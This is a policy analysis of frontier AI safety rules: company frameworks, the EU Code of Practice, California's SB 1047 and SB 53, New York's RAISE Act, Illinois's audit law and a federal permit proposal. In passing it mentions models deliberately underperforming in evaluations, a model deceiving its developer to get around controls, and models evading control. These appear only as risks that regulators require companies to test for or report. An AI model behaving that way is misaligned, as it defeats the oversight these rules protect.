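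Competition is the other reason. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly, judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. If every company reserves the right to relax when another does, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them, although a company that stopped alone might achieve little.

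The first reason justifies flexibility about methods, but it does less to justify leaving the risk limit and the required confidence blank. A judgement that a 1 in 10,000 chance of mass death is too high stays valid when models improve and tests go out of date, so a company could fix that figure and still change how it estimates the risk. The company might reply that its estimates are too poor for the figure to mean much, but then it should also be less sure that its models are acceptably safe.

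The main difficulty, which Anthropic concedes in its own policy, is that "one actor's view" of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Anthropic concludes that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers, deciding which of them must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate. In his November essay, Amodei goes further and calls for laws requiring risk assessments, audits and evaluators embedded in the companies. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft federal bill. Until such a law exists, Anthropic's chief executive and an employee of the company decide whether its arguments are strong enough.

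## The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires a company that provides a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A regulator can challenge the company's risk assessment. Systemic risk is, roughly, the danger of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, these duties normally apply if the developer used more than 10^25 operations to train the model, and the European Commission can designate other models with comparable capabilities.

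The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Act gives little detail on how to carry them out. The Commission therefore appointed independent experts to draft the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which it released in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risk (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Companies that have not signed may comply in their own way, although the Commission draws on the Code when assessing their methods, as GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains. Signing does not protect a company from enforcement, because following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

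The Commission has been able to enforce the duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. According to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can demand information, request access to a model for its own evaluations, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the legal publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes.

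### From a list of risks to a decision

Signatories promise to complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the EU market, and to repeat it if something seriously undermines their reasons for thinking the model safe. They describe the procedure in a Safety and Security Framework, which is much like the policies companies published after the Seoul summit. During development they run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a set amount of training.

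The assessment starts with a list of risks. The company must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. It must also look for others, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios for how each could come about. Because the four are compulsory, a company cannot leave one out to avoid an awkward subject. OpenAI's 2025 framework did not track manipulation, for instance, but OpenAI has to assess it as a signatory.

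Next, the company analyses each risk. It tests the model, collects outside information such as incident records and forecasts, and works out how harm could occur. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Samwald and colleagues allow the estimate to be a number or a rating in words, such as "moderate" or "critical".

The company then defines risk tiers, which work like capability thresholds. The tiers must be "measurable" and defined by what a model can do. The company describes the safeguards each tier would require, estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached, and justifies why using the tiers this way keeps the risk acceptable. For risks outside the compulsory four, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

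The Code requires at least one tier above the model's current ability, which makes a company consider the next level of danger before a model reaches it. OpenAI's Astra, for example, has already reached the higher of the company's two cybersecurity levels. If OpenAI uses those levels as its tiers under the Code, it must add a higher one before it can put Astra on the EU market.

Finally, signatories decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. They "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using the model if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. If they have not, or if they can foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable, they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary".

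This wording closes a gap in the Seoul commitments, which allowed a company to proceed when it was unsure about its safeguards. A signatory to the Code that is unsure has not determined that the risk is acceptable, so it may not proceed. The company bears the burden of proof, but it is also the first judge of whether it has met that burden, and the Code gives no figure for acceptable risk.

### The safety margin

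The Code does not set a level of confidence either. Instead, the company has to include a safety margin when it applies its tiers. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in:

- the sources of the risk, such as "capability improvements after the time of assessment";
- the assessment, such as "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments", where under-elicitation means that the testers failed to draw out everything the model can do;
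- the safeguards, such as "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted".

The safety margin scales the demand for evidence indirectly. A company with weak tests or untried safeguards faces more uncertainty, so it has to keep its model further below the risk tier than a company with better evidence.

Suppose a company decides that its ordinary safeguards keep the risk of cyberattacks acceptable as long as a model solves fewer than 60% of a set of hacking exercises. Its new model solves 45%, but the testers spent only three days on it, and similar quick tests have underestimated scores by as much as 20 points. With a 20-point margin, the company must treat the score as 65%, so it cannot release the model without stronger safeguards. The company then tests the model for a month, gives it better tools and brings in an outside team. The score rises to 50%, but the company can now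 justify a margin of 6 points, so it treats the score as 56% and may release the model with its ordinary safeguards.

The model looked more dangerous after the second round, but it passed because the company knew more about it. Under this rule, developers benefit from investigating their own models, as they should under a proportionality clause. The rule's weakness is that the company chooses the margin. If it had chosen a margin of 10 points in the first round, the model would have passed with a total of 55% after three days of testing.

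The reference to historical accuracy gives outsiders something to check, since a company that has often underestimated its models would struggle to defend a narrow margin. Anthropic's admission that it recognised an acceleration in its own research only afterwards would weaken its case for one. But the company does not have to state how likely it is that its six points will be enough. The words "appropriate for the systemic risk" also suggest a wider margin for a possible pandemic than for a smaller harm, but they give no method for working out how much wider.

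Signatories to the Code commit to having a safety margin and must give the AI Office the details. NIST's draft guidance only recommends that developers consider a similar one.

### How scrutiny rises with risk

The Code's proportionality clause is in its recitals, the opening statements that guide how people interpret the rest. Under this clause, "the degree of scrutiny in systemic risk assessment and mitigation" should be "proportionate to the systemic risks". This applies "in particular" to the level of detail in documentation and reporting.

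This clause asks for scrutiny, which is closer to effort than to confidence, so it has the same weakness as the 2017 Asilomar Principles. It also gives companies a reason to do less for models they consider less risky.

Two other recitals limit how much a company can reduce its scrutiny. Signatories accept that they will often have to use "at least the state of the art", unless they can "conclusively" rule out the risk with a less advanced method. They also recognise the precautionary principle, particularly for risks where poor scientific data prevent a complete assessment, so a lack of evidence is a weak reason for light scrutiny. State-of-the-art methods can still be weak, in which case the company has to compensate with a wider safety margin.

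The rule on testing safeguards is more concrete. A company must test them at a "breadth and depth appropriate for the extent to which" its decision relies on them. Light testing is enough if the model would be nearly harmless without safeguards, but if a filter is all that makes a dangerous model acceptable, the company must try hard to break it. The Ministry of Defence's clause on safeguards follows the same logic. The leading companies now rely on safeguards against biological misuse, so they can expect to have to test those safeguards heavily.

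### What counts as a rigorous test

Signatories must conduct their evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour". This means the results must be accurate within the test (internal validity), be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside it (external validity), and be reproducible by others. Large samples and repeated runs help with internal validity, and a company can support external validity by documenting how the test differs from real conditions.

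Testers must also minimise the risk that they miss some of a model's abilities or that it deliberately underperforms. They must be at least as good at drawing out its abilities as the attackers in the scenario, so the effort required rises with the attackers' skill, as in the UK institute's cyber template. They should have access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days of testing appropriate for most risks and methods, so the three-day test in the example would be too short for most risks.

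A company can skip part of the work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier "safe reference model". The company must know the earlier model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The earlier model must also have been on the market before the Code came out, or have completed the full procedure and had its report delivered to the AI Office.

A new model then qualifies for a given risk if it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. If the model qualifies, the company does not need outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the company also does not need to update its report every six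 months.

This is a sensible use of proportionality, because evidence about one model can support a claim about a weaker one. It mostly benefits companies behind the frontier, since a model that advances the frontier will usually score higher than its predecessors on the benchmarks. The provision for older models is harder to defend, because it lets a company use a model from before July 2025 as its reference even if nobody assessed that model under the Code.

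For all other models, both the company's own team and independent evaluators must test for each systemic risk. The independent evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. If the company cannot find qualified evaluators after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, it may rely on its own tests. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, which in practice should mean a wider margin. This exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release, but a company that expects to pass easily has little reason to search hard.

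The evaluators have no vote on the release, but the company explains in its report whether and how their findings influenced its decision. When outside researchers test a model after release, the company normally cannot delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. METR lacked this protection in its first review of Anthropic's Risk Report.

### What the company decides and what the AI Office can contest

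| | The company decides | The AI Office can contest |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Which risks to add to the compulsory four | Whether the company has missed one |
| Tiers | Where the tiers lie and what is acceptable | Whether the tiers are measurable and the justification holds |
| Margin | How wide it is | Whether it allows for the known uncertainties |
| Evidence | Which tests and evaluators to use | Whether the tests are rigorous, if necessary by testing the model itself |
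| Release | Whether to go ahead | Whether the model may stay on the market |

The company does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. It has to submit its Model Report, including the justification, by the time it places the model on the market. It may submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons. The AI Office may therefore first read the justification after the public already has the model, and would then have to act to stop it.

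In its report to the AI Office, the company must justify in detail its conclusion that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and describe the safety margins it used. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and update the report if one of them arises. For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials can examine more than the summary score. The company must supply more samples on request.

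The Code separates the people in a company who manage risk from those who check them. One arrangement it accepts is to put an executive with no responsibility for research or products in charge of monitoring risk. That executive may judge the evidence more independently than a head of product would, though both work for the same company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives companies a detailed checklist for dividing these roles.

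Critics object that companies justify criteria they wrote themselves. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the Code leaves companies discretion over what counts as an adequate justification, and that many of their choices that look technical are value judgements. For example, when OpenAI's Astra refused a task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI made the cautious choice to count the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Another company could count refusals as failures and report a lower score for an identical model.

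GovAI reaches a similar conclusion about biological risks. Companies have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and report these risks, and officials struggle to compare the results because methods, baselines and formats differ.

The usual reply is that fixed figures would be premature. Samwald and colleagues write that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge". Martino Lena accepts much of this and calls it "overly optimistic" to ask regulators for fixed safety standards when the technology moves so fast. Lena instead proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which companies make value judgements. Companies would have to disclose and explain each judgement, but could still choose as they liked.

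The reply is persuasive about test scores, since a pass mark set in 2025 would mean little for the models of late 2026, but it does not explain why companies should report their estimates in different terms. If every company had to state its margins and past errors in a common format, the AI Office could ask why one used a margin of 5 points when a rival with similar tests used 20. Officials would still need some view of how much risk is acceptable, but they could spot outliers without one.

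### Enforcement in 2026

The AI Office had 36 people in its evaluation unit when its powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue" with the company and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

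According to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for companies whose models carry systemic risk. On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that the Commission had not previously publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. By late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

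Incidents matter under the Code because they can show that an assessment was wrong. Signatories promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and they may also have to update their Model Report. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. If some are not, the AI Office could miss some of the evidence it needs to judge whether a company's safety margin was wide enough.

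The AI Office is also working out who counts as an independent evaluator. At a workshop in July, it proposed a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reported in October that experts' feedback was mostly positive, with some concerns. The AI Office has since invited experts to discuss evaluations by people embedded in AI companies, and Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. But critics within the EU have faulted the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

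EU legislators amended the AI Act in 2026, and the whole Act will apply only from 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on schedule. In November 2026, Martino Lena described the next revision of the Code as still to come. Until the AI Office publicly rejects a company's justification and explains why, other companies can only guess how wide an "appropriate" margin must be.

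## State laws in California and New York

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have set by law what a developer must show before training or releasing a frontier model. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Legislators reworded the bill's demand for evidence several times before passing it, and the dated drafts show what difference each change would have made.

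### The February draft

The first draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its central concept was a "hazardous capability", which a model had if it could enable a mass-casualty attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or something comparably severe. The harm also had to be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had retrained the model.

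Before training, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". That meant it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. Suppose the developer's evidence suggests that the model is harmless, but its own experts see a 5% chance that this is wrong. The developer has shown that a hazardous capability is unlikely but has hardly excluded the possibility. The word "reasonably" softens the test, but doubt still counts against the developer, as it did when Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

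Because a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet, the draft allowed the developer to make the determination if the new model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than one that had already qualified. The EU's Code of Practice later allowed a similar comparison with a "safe reference model". A determination was unreasonable if the developer ignored a foreseeable risk or a weakness in its tests, including one that a rival or the U.S. AI Safety Institute had already identified. The standard would therefore have become stricter as more risks and weaknesses became known.

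Failing the test did not stop a developer from training the model, because the determination only granted an exemption. Without that exemption, the developer had to secure the model, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would have no hazardous capability or that the safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harm. The developer also could not train or release the model if an "unreasonable risk" of such harm remained.

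The bill therefore contained all three phrases from the start, and each served a different purpose. Legislators later deleted the exemption, replaced "assurance" with "care", and kept the ban on release.

| Draft | Exemption | Safety protocol | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | If the developer can "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability | "Reasonable assurance" of no hazardous capability, or of sufficient safeguards | Banned for non-exempt models if an "unreasonable risk" remains |
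| June 2024 | None | "Reasonable assurance" that the model poses no unreasonable risk | Banned if there is an "unreasonable risk" |
| August 2024 | None | Protections that meet a duty of "reasonable care" | Banned if there is an "unreasonable risk" |

In the spring, legislators renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional, but kept the words "reasonably exclude", according to the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). In June, they replaced the exemption with a requirement that every covered model have a protocol giving reasonable assurance that the model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis prepared for a hearing on 18 June.

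This widened the duty, because no developer could avoid it, and changed what developers had to show. A model with a hazardous capability could satisfy the June draft if its safeguards kept the risk reasonable. The committee's analysis quotes the 2023 pause letter at length, including the sentence that says confidence must increase with a system's potential effects, but the analysis's summary of the bill includes no such scaling.

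### From assurance to care

Accountants use "reasonable assurance" for a high but not absolute level of confidence that a company's accounts are free of serious errors, and American nuclear regulators use the phrase when they license reactors. Assurance concerns a result, whereas reasonable care is a standard of conduct. A person meets it by doing what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation, even if the outcome is bad.

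A developer might run the best tests available and still not know whether its model would help someone make a pathogen. That uncertainty means it has not provided assurance, but it may well have taken reasonable care, since no competent developer could have tested the model better. The developer therefore has an argument that it would not have had under the June draft, though a court could still decide that a reasonable developer would have held the model back until it knew more.

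The change came with amendments in August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains that the amendments adopted the most common standard in negligence law because models can behave in unexpected ways and developers cannot foresee every harm. The scientists at the Venice dialogue started from much the same uncertainty but called for high-confidence safety cases. Whether uncertainty should lower the standard or delay the release depends on who should bear the risk. Under a standard of care, the public bears the harms that a careful developer could not have foreseen.

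Reasonable care has an advantage over most of the wording in other proposals, because courts already have a way to require more of it as the possible harm grows. They weigh the probability and severity of an injury against the burden of preventing it, a test that Judge Learned Hand put as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant who omits a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of injury without it, and L the size of the loss.

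Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $20 million and reduce the chance of a disaster by 1 in 1,000. If the disaster would cause $500 million of damage, the extra month prevents $500,000 of damage on average, and the developer can reasonably skip it. If the disaster would cause $100 billion of damage, 200 times as much, the extra month prevents $100 million on average, and skipping it would be negligent.

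This calculation requires a probability, and nobody has the accident records to estimate one for a new frontier model. It also permits any risk, however large, that would cost more to remove than its removal is worth. The developer can stop reducing risk roughly when the cost of doing more equals the benefit, whereas British defence contractors must continue until the cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

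The version that the California Legislature passed listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol was worse than, comparable to or better than those of developers with similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously it investigated, documented and managed the risks.

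The comparison with other developers gives courts something concrete to examine, but a developer could easily pass it if every company's protocol were weak. The bill addressed this by making all four considerations "relevant but not conclusive". This follows the older principle that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care, which Hand applied in 1932 to tugboats without radios.

The ban on release was stricter than the duty of care, because it applied however careful the developer had been. But the final text moved the burden of proof from the developer to the state. Under the February text, a developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability did not get the exemption. The final text let a developer release the model on its own judgement, and the state, if it sued, would normally have had to show that the risk was probably unreasonable. The state could have argued that releasing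 a model with, say, a 30% chance of being able to help make a pathogen is itself an unreasonable risk. A court might well have agreed, but it would have had to decide how much risk is unreasonable, because the bill gave no figure.

One clause did require developers to address their own uncertainty. In a statement to the Attorney General, they had to assess the risk that following their protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent critical harm. In Hawkins and Kelly's terms, this concerns the confidence argument, and few other texts directly require developers to address it. But the first statement could be submitted up to 30 days after release, and the bill did not specify any finding that would have made the release unlawful.

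### Deterrence or enforcement before harm

The August amendments followed a campaign by AI companies. In a July letter to the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) objected that the state could sue a company for large penalties because its tests did not provide "reasonable assurance", even if nobody had been harmed. It argued that this might suit a mature industry, but that AI safety was too new to have established best practices. Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. The letter added that state officials with no experience of building frontier models could easily require the wrong things.

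Anthropic proposed to rely on deterrence. Companies would have to publish a protocol, but the state would not control its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, if it made false statements about the protocol, or if a catastrophic risk was imminent. If a weakness in a company's protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability, even if a criminal had misused the model. Anthropic contrasted developers, who can train a model to refuse, with the manufacturer of a terrorist's laptop, who has no realistic way to prevent the attack.

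Under this approach, only the developer judges the evidence before release, and a court reviews it after people have died. Anthropic argued that fear of liability would make companies use their specialised knowledge to find effective precautions, while leaving sceptics free to skip precautions at their own risk. But the harm would fall mainly on other people, and the company could lose no more than it has.

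Suppose a developer worth $20 billion can spend $100 million on a precaution that reduces the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 1,000. On average, the precaution prevents $1 billion of damage but saves the company only $20 million, because the company can lose at most $20 billion. If it considers only its own finances, it will not spend the money. Liability therefore stops increasing with harm once the damage exceeds the company's value, yet a proportionality clause is meant to address the worst disasters. Compulsory insurance could raise this limit, though insurers would need some way to price the risk. Penalties for unsafe conduct before a disaster do not depend on anyone being able to pay for the damage afterwards.

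Wiener accepted much of Anthropic's proposal. The final bill dropped the planned Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator, and limited the main civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. It also made the quality of a developer's safety protocol relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care, as Anthropic had asked. But the Attorney General could still seek a court order before any harm occurred, and the bill still required developers to have an annual independent audit from 2026.

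On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told the governor that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It worried that auditors would have to judge compliance with vague language about "reasonable care", and that court orders issued before any harm occurred could lead to overreach. It also warned that if the law required only transparency, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval.

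In a letter of 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments improved the bill but still opposed it, citing "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

### The governor's veto

Newsom's (2024) main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, which does not discuss assurance or care, was that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He warned that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions of large models, whether or not the models were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions.

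This is an argument about proportionality, and it is partly right, since computing power is only a rough guide to danger. But a general-purpose model can perform a basic function in one request and a dangerous one in the next, so its developer cannot assess it only for its intended uses. The bill also banned release only if a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which a model limited to simple tasks would not pose. Newsom's point about small models supports a broader bill, but his point about basic functions supports a narrower one. In a statement after the veto, Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

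Newsom also wanted any Californian rule to rest on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of how AI capabilities were developing. Legislators would then have to show that the danger was real before they regulated, whereas SB 1047 would have made developers responsible for the safety of their models. Newsom agreed, however, that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. In its analysis of the bill that succeeded SB 1047, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that early measures based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could make it impossible to reduce the risk in time.

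### What California requires now

Newsom signed that successor, Wiener's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) describes SB 53 as a transparency law that the Attorney General enforces with civil penalties.

Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers have lighter reporting duties. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The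 incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

These figures measure the size of a harm, not its probability. Only the word "material" might exclude a remote chance of harm, and the definition doesn't quantify it. The definition determines which risks a company must write about, but the company may still release a model that poses one of them.

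SB 53 does not specify how much safety evidence a developer needs to release a model. It drops SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk and its duty to take reasonable care. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that SB 53 also does not make developers liable for harm, and that Wiener ended one message about the new bill with the words "No liability". California therefore adopted the transparency in Anthropic's 2024 proposal but left out the liability that was supposed to make companies' protocols effective. The state has no special duty of care to enforce against AI developers, but anyone injured by a model can still sue for negligence, because Californian law already requires everyone to take ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *SB 1047 (Wiener)* explained.

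SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks. If a company publishes a promise not to release a model without a safety case that its board has approved, and then does so anyway, the state can fine it. The company's wording becomes the legal standard, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep that wording vague. A court could much more easily find that a company broke a promise to keep the yearly risk below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence than a promise like OpenAI's to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A company can also rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

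The closest the law comes to a standard of evidence is its rule that developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Before passage, legislators exempted good-faith statements that were "reasonable under the circumstances", according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A company therefore needs a reasonable basis for announcing that its model is safe. It also complies, and may release the model, if it truthfully announces that it does not know whether the model is safe.

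According to the same analysis, legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation that caused harm was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, which would be $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

Anthropic (2025) cited the lessons of SB 1047 when it endorsed SB 53, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The law addresses one concern from Anthropic's August 2024 letter, that nobody could check whether companies followed their own policies, but does little about the other, that companies could declare weak practices. The same letter, now over two years old, suggested that prescriptive rules might make more sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established.

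### New York's RAISE Act

New York went through a similar change in less than a year. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, passed by the legislature in June 2025, barred developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). The Act also required developers to have a safety protocol and safeguards to prevent such risks. The passed text revived the ban from SB 1047, which specified neither the limit on risk nor a level of confidence.

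Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to the encyclopaedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. She complained in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. This criticism has some force, because a developer could not have worked out from the words "unreasonable risk" how safe its model had to be. Legislators removed the ban and brought the Act into line with California's law, though they could have answered the criticism by stating a limit or telling a regulator to set one.

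Hochul signed the amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The legislative findings in the amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) include an explicit proportionality clause. It states that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", and that this care should be "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". However, the findings explain why the legislature acted and do not create duties. The clause also applies proportionality to developers' conduct and does not mention evidence.

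The operative sections require a large developer to describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and uses third parties to assess the risks. It must also describe how it reviews its assessments and the "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally, but it decides for itself what counts as adequate. Its report on a new model must summarise the results of its risk assessments, but the developer may publish the report on the day of release, so nobody outside the company has to see the evidence before it decides to release the model.

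New York's regulator will receive more information than the public. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers must send a new office in the Department of Financial Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Over time the office could compare what companies predicted with what happened, much as the scientists at the first International Dialogue wanted. The department might also use its broad rulemaking power to ask for more detailed evidence, but the Act's transparency requirements set no standard that the evidence must meet before a developer releases a model.

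### The audit in Illinois

Illinois enacted a law, Senate Bill 315, in July 2026. It closely follows the laws of California and New York but also requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Companies must be audited every year and publish redacted reports of the audits, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), unless Congress overrides the state laws before then.

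The auditors will assess whether the company has complied with the law. Under SB 1047, that would have included judging whether the company had taken reasonable care, and so how good its tests and safeguards were. In Illinois, the auditor mainly has to compare the company's conduct with the framework the company wrote. If the framework requires ten outside experts to try to break a safeguard, the auditor can check that they did, but if it requires only that managers "review" the safeguard, the auditor can confirm that a meeting took place.

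## Federal bills and blocking powers in the United States

The laws in California, New York and Illinois let the developer decide whether to release a model. Several federal proposals, none of them enacted, would let someone else stop a release. They differ mainly in whether the developer must satisfy an authority before release (a permit system) or may release the model unless an official or a judge finds it too dangerous (a blocking power).

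### A permit the developer has to earn

In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy, a research organisation in Washington, published a model bill, a complete draft for legislators to adopt. It would have created a federal agency for frontier AI and sorted AI systems into tiers of concern. Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the main definitions in *RTFB* and goes through the bill section by section.

| Concern | Which systems | What the developer must do |
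|---|---|---|
| Low | Those without capabilities "likely to pose major security risks"; at first, those trained with fewer than 10^24 operations | Nothing |
| Medium | Those with "a small chance" of acquiring such a capability | Register the training plan, test monthly, and stop training at a score of 80% on certain benchmarks |
| High | Those with at least one such capability, or "at or very near the frontier" | Obtain permits |
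| Extremely high | For the agency to define within 12 months | For the agency to decide within 30 months |

The high tier included frontier systems because they pose threats "that are not yet fully understood". A developer could therefore face the stricter duties before anyone had found a dangerous capability. Unfamiliar circumstances were enough to require a permit here, whereas the Ministry of Defence's 2007 clause called for an unspecified amount of extra evidence in such circumstances.

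The developer of a high-concern system would need separate permits for its hardware, for training, for holding the model's weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned) and for deployment. Three randomly chosen judges, with help from technical evaluators, would normally decide each application within 60 days, scoring it against rubrics. The rubrics for a training permit included the model's maximum intended capabilities, the developer's explanation of why those were safe, and a theory predicting how the capabilities would develop. The rubrics for a deployment permit included evidence that the system was "robustly aligned" and a plan for shutting it down.

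The bill put the burden of proof on the applicant but left the agency to set the pass mark and update its criteria at least once a year. A scoring system can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose the agency awards up to 20 points for each of five criteria and requires 70. A developer with full marks for monitoring, shutdown and security, and 10 points for tracing misuse, would get a deployment permit with no points for alignment. The agency could prevent this by setting a minimum for each criterion. Mowshowitz, who supported much of the bill, wanted more of the rubrics to be firm requirements, partly because a company could spend heavily on a model without knowing what would get it approved.

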